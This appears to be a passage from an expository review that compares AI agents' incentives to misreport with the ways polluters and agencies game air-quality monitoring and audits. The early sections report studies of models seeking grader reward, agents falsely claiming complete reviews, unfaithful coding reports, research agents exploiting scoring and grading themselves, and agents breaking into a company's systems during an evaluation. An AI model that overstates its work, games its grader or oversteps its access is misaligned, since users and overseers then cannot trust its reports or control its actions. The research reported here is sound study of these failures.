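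Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the causal link in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks.

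The "grader gap" is how much more often a model uses list comprehensions when it believes the grader prefers them than when it believes the leadership does. If the copies with these two beliefs use them 80% and 30% of the time, respectively, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it to please them. In other versions of the test, the opposing authority was the user or a fictional EU regulation.

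To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 without that training. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

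They then tested several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps for other authorities stayed small. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made this model more responsive to what it believed graders wanted, even when users or developers wanted something else. This is evidence against the view that reward only builds habits, but it comes from a single training run, and safety training might change the result.

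Using the same method, Højmark and colleagues found that the model's honesty could depend on what it believed graders reward. They gave one copy of the model the belief that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, and the other the belief that graders reward honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The difference in belief had little effect on how honestly the model behaved early in training, but a large effect late in training.

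A model like this may report accurately as long as it believes that a grader rewards accuracy. Removing the reward for high self-grades, as Africa and Ting did, would not necessarily stop it from inflating them, because it might still believe that the grader rewards high grades.

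## Studies of how accurately AI agents report their own work

Companies and programmers use language models as agents that work on a task for minutes or hours, opening files, running commands and editing code. When an agent finishes, it writes a report of what it did, and its user may read little else. The software around the agent also records every command and its output, so researchers can check the report against that record.

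### File reviews with a complete record

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They define an agent as overclaiming if its final message reports work that its own record shows it did not do, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of the work.

Each of the five tests asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. One collection contains 240 mathematical proofs awaiting approval, and another contains 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The other three contain code for a billing service (100 files), a cloud infrastructure (100 files) and a payments service (221 files). Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers. The instructions were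 neutral and asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. Every collection fitted within each proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight were proprietary and ran in their developers' own software. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

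The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of a command. Even by this lenient test, agents left files unread in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final message of each incomplete run with the list of unread files. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the unread files in 213, and admitted leaving files unread in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the false claims and the omissions misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

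An agent may have good reasons not to read everything. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Agents could also mislead with true statements. GPT-5.6-terra said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them.

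| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
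| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The last three columns give shares of the runs with unread files. Models differed in how often they misled and in how they did it. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the unread files, whereas Claude Opus 5 always either admitted to them or claimed to have read everything.

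Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The unread files explain much of this difference. Across all runs, agents reported a defect 83% of the time if they had seen all the evidence for it, and 2% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (77%), partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete, while a user who believes that the agent has read everything has little reason to look again.

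Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring them to delegate parts of the task to helper agents in half of the runs and forbidding it in the other half. With helpers, agents reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, but this rise is hard to interpret because helpers completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, and the remaining incomplete reviews came from a different mix of models. As a share of all runs, misleading reviews fell from 46% to 30.5%. In both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less misleading about incomplete reviews.

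The lenient reading test probably makes agents look more honest than they were. Of the runs that counted as complete, 18% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the text of the 240 proofs, claimed to have read all of them, and passed the test.

Using a language model as judge adds a different uncertainty. The researchers had it classify each incomplete run eight times, and all eight classifications matched for 91% of the runs. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. When its classifications varied, most of the differences were over whether an agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap. This makes the combined figure of 80.4% more reliable than the separate figures for false claims and omissions.

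The rates also shouldn't be taken as typical of agents' work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks laborious, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have disadvantaged Anthropic's models.

### Reports from ordinary programming

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched records of 20,574 real programming sessions from 1,639 software projects for times when a developer objected to something an agent had done. A language model extracted and classified these episodes, and two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

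An agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, for example by announcing success too early. That is about 3,600 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions, although some sessions probably had several. The figure leaves out false reports that the developer believed. Developers objected less often over the period, but a growing share of their objections concerned false reports.

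Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports, each from a different session, whether or not anyone had complained. They compared each report's claims with the agent's record up to that point and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these 162 reports, 100 contained two or more unfaithful claims.

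This rate isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's 80.4%, which covers only incomplete reviews. Yang and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond what the record established, even if it was true. But they left some claims unresolved because the record was insufficient, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones.

To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers analysed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another announced that a repaired service was running and healthy, based on an outdated health check of the version from before the repair.

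These cases came from the episodes Tang and colleagues had already classified, and the 435 sampled reports came from one of the two collections of sessions they used. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence.

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, using the model GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. A payer could use such a checker as a cheap audit, but it relies on the agent's own records, so it wouldn't catch an agent that ran too few tests and said so.

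### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Some agents now run scientific experiments and write papers about them. In one benchmark, nine agents each wrote one follow-up study to each of 15 recent papers, and a language model judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions for research integrity. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) asked whether the agents had invented their results, as commentators often assume.

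The researchers classified 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 211 that were experimental results, 53 lacked support. Six of these had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 matched a number that belonged to something else, such as another experiment or another statistic. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of the overhead of a quantum circuit, but in the agent's files 1.57 was how many seconds a step took. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average error, or credited a new method with the score of the baseline it was meant to beat.

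The split between 47 and six may understate how often agents invent numbers. To check their method, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported results, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590. About 88% of the altered values still matched some number in the agent's files, so an invented result would often look like a misplaced one. Some of the original matches are less likely to be coincidences, such as a baseline's score that appears to four decimal places under the new method's name.

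An audit that only checks whether a number appears in the files would miss nearly all of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the wording around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were properly supported. But most of the results it couldn't certify were also sound, so a payer who treated them as false would punish many accurate reports. Verdicts on whole papers also depended on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, the original judge passed 6 for integrity, and a second judge, built on another company's model, passed 12.

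### Agents that produce both the result and the evidence

An agent that runs the whole study can influence the test as well as the report. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 research tasks, each with a score to reach, and didn't suggest that they exploit the scoring. The models still exploited it in 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks, such as carrying out an analysis and reporting the findings, and in 2.9% of runs on narrow tasks, which required a working program.

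Every model exploited the scoring on at least three tasks, and the type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. When asked to certify the quality of a model, every agent that attempted the task wrote its own evaluation and graded itself. Exploitation was most common where the agent produced the figure that determined its score, as in the invented clinic's contract. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so the tenfold gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's control over that figure.

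Agents often seem to have come across opportunities to exploit while working. In 51 runs where the researchers could identify the first sign of exploitation, it appeared a median of 71% of the way through. In 27 of these runs, it followed something the agent had noticed, such as a loose scoring rule.

In separate runs where Huang and colleagues permitted exploitation, reviewers who saw only the submitted code and score missed 33 of 505 confirmed exploits. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on a more serious case. The month before, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

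Reviewers can't detect some faults from the output alone. Suppose a study calls for 24 runs, and the agent reports the average of the 20 that succeeded. Those 20 results may be consistent, so a reviewer would have to know that the study called for 24 to notice that four are missing.

In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose fixing such terms in a "study contract" before the work begins. The contract states the question, the data, the comparisons, the measures, the expected runs and the evidence each claim will need. The agent must then account for all 24 runs, including the failures. It may adapt the study under rules set out in the contract, but it can't approve its own departures from them. The scheme also needs an experiment record that the agent can't rewrite.

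Waks and Glocker tried the idea on eight small study packages they had written, each in a sound version and a faulty one. They showed the packages to 18 commercial language models without telling them what the approved study required. When a package contradicted itself, for instance by drawing a broad conclusion from narrow evidence, at least 16 models flagged it. Only one flagged a missing results file, and two flagged a missing statement of how the data had been divided. When the models didn't flag a faulty package, they usually declined to judge it rather than calling it sound.

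A simple program that had the contract caught all eight faults, but it also had a rule written for each fault, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well contracts would work in practice. It does support the narrower point that reviewers can't notice what is missing from a study unless they know what it promised.

### Possible causes of false reports

None of these studies varied what an agent gained from its report, so they can't show that reward caused the false reports. The agents may have made mistakes, not known what they had done, or learned in training that reports of success are rewarded.

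Smyth and colleagues found signs of plain error when they gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it for the usual approval. In some runs, the model approved the proof and, in describing it, replaced the faulty step with the correct one without saying so. In those runs it also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected to see. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise interpret misplaced numbers as a sign that the writing was no longer based on the records.

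If agents misreported their work only through random mistakes, they would sometimes understate it too, but these studies could easily miss that. OverclaimBench labels a run complete once the agent has opened every file, whatever the final message says, so it wouldn't record an agent that read everything and claimed less. Developers are also unlikely to complain that an agent did more than it said. Even a clear tendency to overstate wouldn't prove that reward was responsible, because an agent that describes a typical review instead of the one it carried out will usually describe a complete one.

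An agent with helpers may see only their summaries and not know which files they skipped, which could explain part of the delegation result. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without checking them.

An agent working alone had better information, because the output of its own commands had passed through its context. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents working alone had merely lost track of a few files, false claims should have been rare in runs with large gaps. A model can still fail to consult information that it has, however. Asking agents afterwards which files they had left unread would help to show whether this had happened, but Smyth and colleagues avoided such questions so that agents would be less likely to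 suspect a test.

The case for learned incentives relies mostly on other evidence. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Højmark and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, also suggest that training made o3 more responsive to what it believed graders would reward. METR found that agents cheated most on its hardest tasks. This fits an incentive explanation, because doing the work takes more effort as tasks get harder, while claiming to have done it still takes little. But agents also have more chances to make mistakes on hard tasks.

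Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports. A grader that sees only the final message may reward a false claim directly. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished an agent that aims to finish the work from one that aims to say it has finished. The difference would appear only on more laborious tasks, even though no false report was rewarded in training.

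OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models that admitted failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the effect of this training didn't carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious, or other parts of the training still rewarded the appearance of success. Reward may also never have been the main cause of the misleading reports.

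Researchers could test whether rewarding an agent based on its own report leads to false claims by training two copies of one model on the same file reviews. One copy's grader would read only the final message, while the other's would also see which files the agent had opened. If false claims became more common only in the first copy, the likely cause would be the reward based on the message alone.

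## Studies of skipped and anticipated air-quality readings

Air-quality monitoring in the United States offers a better test of incentives than the records of AI agents, because a bad reading has worse consequences for some counties than for others, and officials often know in advance which days will be bad. Economists have used both facts to look for agencies that skip readings and polluters that cut their emissions when a monitor is likely to record them.

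### Local governments that measure their own air

Under the Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for outdoor pollution, and state and local governments run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. In the years these studies mostly cover, a county broke the main limit for fine particles (PM2.5) if its three-year average exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The state then had to draw up a plan for the county, and new factories there had to install the cleanest equipment available, whatever it cost. If the violation continued, the EPA could block highway grants.

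The EPA generally expects a monitor to deliver at least 75% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and it leaves missing days out of the average. An agency can't keep a county from being found in violation by switching the monitor off for months, because the EPA can find a PM2.5 violation from as few as 11 readings in a quarter. But the agency can lower the recorded average by missing days when pollution is high. Suppose a 90-day quarter has 80 days at 13 micrograms per cubic meter and 10 days at 33. The true average is 15.2, but if the monitor misses two of the high-pollution days, the recorded average is 14.8.

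Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, describe this choice with a small model. Each reading costs the agency c, and it faces one penalty for the bad days it reports and another for missing days. It reports every day only if

p_m′(0) ≥ c + p_v′(n_v),

where p_m′(0) is the penalty for the first missing day and p_v′(n_v) is the extra penalty for reporting the last of its n_v bad days. Because the EPA tolerates some missing readings, the left side is close to zero. The model then predicts that the agency will leave out bad days before good ones, much as a clinic with the right to discard results files only the flattering ones. But a clinic sees its result before deciding, while an agency that wants to skip a bad day has to predict it.

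### The monitor in Jersey City

Many local agencies issue public alerts, often a day ahead, when they forecast unhealthy air. In many states, the same agency makes the forecasts and runs the monitors. Mu and colleagues therefore used alerts as a record of what officials expected, and tested whether monitors were more likely to miss readings around the time of an alert.

Mu and colleagues began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, the closure of two lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge, later found to be political revenge, caused days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault, and the gap did begin three days before the lanes closed. The researchers examined how the monitor operated around 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, and did not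 try to settle what happened that September.

For each alert, they noted whether the monitor produced a reading on each day from 30 days before to 30 days after. The capture rate is the share of scheduled days with a reading. Their test statistic was

T = (average capture rate within 3 days of the alert) − (average capture rate 11 to 30 days away from it).

The monitor usually captured data on 88% of days, and T was −10 percentage points. The largest drop, on the alert day and the day before, was 28.6 points, or about 33% of the usual rate. The monitor worked on 12 or 13 of the 21 alert days. At its usual rate it would have worked on 18 or 19, so the headline figure for this monitor depends on about six missing days.

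To see whether chance could explain the drop, Mu and colleagues assigned the 21 alerts to random dates and recalculated T, repeating this 5,000 times. In 1.4% of the runs, the difference was at least as large in either direction. About one in 70 of the more than a thousand monitors would show a difference this large by chance, but the researchers had picked this one beforehand because of the bridge incident.

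### More than 1,300 monitors

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, including the one in Jersey City. These monitors measured six pollutants and were supposed to sample every day, at least in season. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about 68 of them. The test flagged 159, or 11.7%. The test detects changes in either direction, so some of the 159 may have sampled more often around alerts, but the excess over chance came from monitors that sampled less.

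Mu and colleagues also applied a stricter procedure that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. It flagged about 70 monitors, of which three or four should be false alarms. The other monitors, taken together, ran normally around alerts, so the results don't suggest that most agencies skip bad days.

The 14 metropolitan areas with the most flagged monitors contained nearly 60% of all flagged monitors, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these areas than for others. In Phoenix, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, where chance would produce about four. In Los Angeles, it flagged 4 of 72, which is about what chance would produce.

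Flagging also varied with a county's incentives. Monitors were more likely to be flagged in counties that had broken a federal limit during the study, but this held only for monitors whose sampling dropped around alerts. Among monitors in those counties, the pattern was clearer where pollution was more expensive to reduce.

### Innocent explanations

Mu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that their results come from monitors breaking down more often in dirty air or bad weather. The EPA requires PM2.5 monitors to handle concentrations of at least 200 micrograms, and more than 99% of daily readings were below 100. Failed quality checks usually remove long stretches of data, whereas the gaps they found were short. At flagged monitors, sampling often began to fall several days before the alert, as pollution was building up.

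The researchers also trained three kinds of statistical model to predict missing days from the weather, and none did better than always guessing that the monitor was working. This test is weak on its own, because "working" would also have been the best guess for the Jersey City monitor on alert days, when it still worked more often than not. The result was the same when the researchers gave missing days more weight in training, which partly answers this objection.

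For PM2.5, the researchers also estimated what the flagged monitors would have recorded on the days they missed. Very high pollution was more common on those days than on days with readings, while other monitors showed no difference. The researchers conclude that flagged monitors miss high-pollution days in general, not only around alerts. But this result partly follows from how they chose the monitors, since a monitor that misses alert days will tend to miss high-pollution days.

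EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies may instead be taking monitors offline for maintenance when they expect a bad episode, so that the monitors work properly when the pollution arrives. The researchers reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. That is a good reason to reschedule the maintenance, but it doesn't show that the agencies meant to miss the peaks. A shared maintenance routine could also explain why flagged monitors cluster in certain cities. It is less clear why such a routine would be more common in counties that had broken a limit, unless agencies there maintain their monitors more carefully.

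There is therefore good evidence that some monitors miss bad days more often than chance would allow, but weaker evidence that anyone planned it. Maintenance logs might help distinguish planned gaps from unplanned ones. A monitor that misses the worst days understates average pollution whatever the reason.

### Filling in the missing days

If the EPA replaced missing readings with estimates, agencies would gain less by skipping bad days. Mu and colleagues tested two ways of making such estimates for PM2.5. The simpler one averages the readings of other monitors within 20 miles and gives the nearer ones more weight, in inverse proportion to their distance. If a monitor 5 miles away reads 30 and one 10 miles away reads 18, the estimate is

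(30/5 + 18/10) / (1/5 + 1/10) = 26.

These estimates explained 81% of the variation in true readings on days when those were available. But they covered only 39% of the missing values, because many monitors had no working neighbour close enough. The method would also fail if neighbouring monitors skipped the same days, which is a concern when flagged monitors cluster. The second method combines satellite data, weather and chemical models into estimates for every square kilometre. It covers every missing day but is harder for outsiders to check.

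A tougher rule already applies to power plants in the EPA's Acid Rain Program, which have to measure their own chimney emissions. If a plant records sulphur dioxide data for less than 90% of hours, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Missing data therefore count against the plant, just as expired readings gave clinics a low default score. Plants now record data for about 99% of hours. As with the clinics, though, the rule also penalizes honest operators whose monitors break down. A neutral estimate avoids that penalty, and Mu and colleagues suggest that it could at least prompt an investigation.

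The harm from skipped readings is estimated at 7.6 avoidable deaths a year for each flagged PM2.5 monitor, worth about $67 million. This estimate is fragile because it assumes that each additional recorded day above the daily limit makes a county 9.6 percentage points more likely to face penalties, a number that comes from a correlation. It also treats every missing day above the limit as a strategic omission, although even an honest agency would miss some.

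### One day in six

Monitors that follow their schedule can still give a misleading average. Many particle monitors collect dust on a filter that someone has to fetch and weigh, so daily sampling is expensive. The EPA estimated in 1993 that it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of particle monitors followed the six-day schedule. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance, so anyone can find out when these monitors will be running.

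Eric Zou, the third author of the previous study, used satellite data from those 13 years in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much the particles in the air weaken sunlight. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored one. On average, it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends.

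A gap of this size matters only to a county near the limit. If pollution at ground level fell by the same proportion on monitored days, a county with a true average of 15.2 micrograms would record just under 15.

The schedule makes innocent explanations much less plausible here than in the study of missing readings. A six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, so weekly changes in traffic and work cancel out, and there is no reason to expect the weather to follow the EPA's calendar. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around sites that measured hazardous pollutants on mostly the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to meet. When the EPA's network lost a six-day site, the days it would have sampled could still be identified from the calendar, and the gap around the former site disappeared.

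These closures also show where the gap came from. Pollution at the closed sites rose on days that had been monitored and hardly changed on other days, compared with similar sites that stayed open. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days without raising them later to compensate. The air was cleaner on those days, but it was a poor guide to the rest of the week.

### Who responds to the calendar

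The gap exceeded 7% when a county's PM2.5 in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms, and disappeared when it had been far below that level. Zou argues that this suggests local governments are responsible, because factories rarely have access to last month's readings and would struggle to coordinate.

Public warnings provide more direct evidence. When agencies expect bad air, they ask residents to drive less and save energy. Earlier research found that such warnings reduced traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3 to 3.5%. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a day when particle monitors were due to run. He estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the warnings.

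The warnings show that some officials respond to the calendar, but agencies issued them on only about 1% of days, so they can't account for much of the 1.6% average gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many jobs in wood products or mining. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they may find it easy to move work between days. Zou has no records of individual plants doing so, and no direct evidence that officials asked them to. His study establishes that somebody was responding to the schedule, but doesn't identify who was responsible for most of the reduction.

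Zou thought coal-fired power stations were unlikely to be involved, because many run around the clock and changing their output is expensive. But a station can change its emissions without changing its output.

### Emissions that depend on the wind

In *Go with the Wind*, Sun (2025) studied American coal plants from 2011 to 2022. For each day, Sun calculated an index of the wind's direction relative to the plant and the nearest air-quality monitor within 60 miles in a federally managed network. The index is 1 when the wind blows straight from the monitor to the plant, carrying smoke away from the monitor, and −1 when it blows straight from the plant to the monitor.

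An increase of one standard deviation in the index, about 0.7, was associated with 0.8% higher emissions of sulphur dioxide and 0.4% higher emissions of nitrogen oxides. By the same estimates, a complete reversal of the wind would change sulphur dioxide emissions by about 2%. The plants burned no more fuel when the wind was favourable, but they emitted more of both pollutants per unit of fuel. Sun suggests they were partly switching off their pollution controls. Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of fuel, which these controls don't affect, stayed the same.

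When Sun split days by wind direction, the clearest result was a cut of about 1% in sulphur dioxide when the wind blew towards the monitor. The increase when it blew away wasn't statistically significant. This resembles Zou's finding that polluters made an extra effort when a monitor was likely to record them.

Sun cites estimates that removing a ton of sulphur dioxide costs $84 to $265. At that price, an average plant would save only about $20 to $65 a day, even if the wind reversed completely. That is a weak motive for switching equipment off, unless a few plants make large changes and the rest make none. But a plant could also easily afford to reduce its emissions whenever the wind might carry them to a monitor.

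The evidence of intent is weaker here than for the six-day schedule, because wind direction is related to weather, which also affects electricity demand. Sun controls for temperature, rain, wind speed and season, and fuel use stayed steady, which makes demand a less likely explanation. Sun also replaced the real wind directions with random ones 1,000 times and found no comparable effect. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but some other feature of the weather could still explain it, because the random directions are unrelated to the weather too.

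The response was significant only when the plant and monitor were in the same state, which would be expected if state regulators were involved. The difference between same-state and different-state pairs could easily be due to chance for sulphur dioxide, but that is less likely for nitrogen oxides. Sun leaves open whether plants act on their own or local regulators are more lenient when the wind is favourable.

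### Skipping a reading and performing for one

A monitor that is off on a bad day leaves a gap in the record. In Zou's and Sun's studies, the monitor runs as planned and its reading is correct for that place and day, but somebody has adjusted emissions because of the monitor. For an AI agent, deliberately switching off the monitor would be called reward tampering, because it interferes with the information that determines the penalty. Cutting emissions for one day in six is closer to specification gaming, because the polluter does what the rule rewards by keeping the air clean on sampled days, while the EPA wants clean air all year.

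Filling in missing days would reduce the gain from skipping readings, but it wouldn't stop a polluter from polluting less only on the days with readings. Daily sampling would remove the advantage of knowing the sampling schedule. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, even around sites that sampled every third day. Those sites differ from those that sampled every sixth day, but they tend to be in dirtier places, where the incentive should be stronger. But daily sampling doesn't prevent skipping, since all the monitors that Mu and colleagues flagged were supposed to run every day.

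Sampling on random dates would be cheaper than sampling daily, but staff need notice to prepare and collect the filters. The EPA could draw the dates in advance and give them only to local agencies. Zou doubts that the dates would stay secret from polluters, because there are signs that local governments help coordinate the response to the sampling schedule.

Daily or random sampling would not stop plants from adjusting their emissions to the wind, because operators can observe its direction. But coal plants already measure the emissions from their chimneys every hour and send the figures to the EPA. Sun proposes using these figures alongside the air monitors when deciding whether an area complies, so that extra emissions would count wherever the wind carried them.

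## Field experiments and reforms that changed who measures or what is paid

The American studies infer incentives from how people behaved under fixed rules. Elsewhere, funders and governments have changed the rules by paying for reported results, giving auditors a reason to be accurate, automating monitoring, or handing it to outside firms. If the figures move after such a change and nothing else changed at the same time, the old arrangement was probably distorting them.

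### Paying countries for reported vaccinations

In 2000, the GAVI Alliance, an international partnership that funds vaccines in poorer countries, offered eligible African countries a fixed payment for each additional child immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, according to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation. Under this offer, which resembles the invented clinic's contract, the countries reported their own vaccination rates.

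A donor that pays for each additional child vaccinated, rather than for the level of coverage, overpays only if the country's overstatement grows. Suppose a country with a million infants raises its true vaccination rate from 60% to 65% but reports a rise from 60% to 75%. The donor pays for 150,000 additional children when clinics vaccinated only 50,000 more. If the country had instead reported 70% in the first year and 75% in the second, both figures would have been ten points too high, but the payment would have been correct. A country that anticipates the scheme therefore gains from reporting a low starting figure.

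*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compares official statistics from several African countries with independent household surveys. The discrepancies suggest that official figures systematically exaggerate progress. One explanation Sandefur and Glassman support is that governments misreport to foreign donors, and they give payments for vaccination as an example.

The other explanation is that the people who deliver the government's services mislead the government itself. When countries abolished school fees, they began to pay schools a grant for each pupil, so a school could now earn money from pupils who existed only in its register. Before the change, official enrolment figures differed from survey estimates by only 2.4 percentage points. The Center for Global Development reports that the gap then grew by roughly 10 points, with Kenya and Rwanda among the worst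 cases. Free schooling also fills classrooms, so some of the gap may come from overstretched schools keeping poorer records.

A gap between official and survey figures can have other causes too. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had earlier used almost 200 surveys to study this gap in vaccination rates. A Center for Global Development commentary objected that the institute had tested only one explanation, whether a country had an agreement with GAVI, when the countries and surveys must have differed in many other ways. For example, countries poor enough to qualify for the payments might have kept weaker records anyway.

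Surveys have errors too. United Nations University researchers compared COVID-19 vaccination rates from surveys with official rates. The survey figures come from one purposively selected person per household, while the official rates were calculated on the assumption that nobody under 15 received a vaccine. Either choice could create a difference between the two rates without any misreporting.

Gavi says that the gap between official and survey estimates has been stable since 2017. This is the payer's own assessment, and the gap may still be large. But for a donor that pays for increases, the gap's stability matters more than its size, because a constant overstatement adds nothing to the payments.

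### Auditors whom the polluters hired

The best evidence on changing a measurer's incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. A private auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. Auditors can lose their certification for filing false reports, and they may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

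The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the required samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to commission such audits and randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

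- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these back-checks.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants that had kept the old system. They didn't warn the auditors or use the results to set anyone's pay.

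The figures reported under the old system were largely made up. The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit and 7% above it, while back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to make a very clean plant look worse, so many had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

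The table shows how far auditors' reports differed from the back-checks across all pollutants. The last row gives the average gap in standard deviations so that different pollutants can be combined.

| Difference between auditors' reports and back-checks | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Extra readings reported at 75–100% of the limit | 27 points | 9 points |
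| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 | 0.09 |

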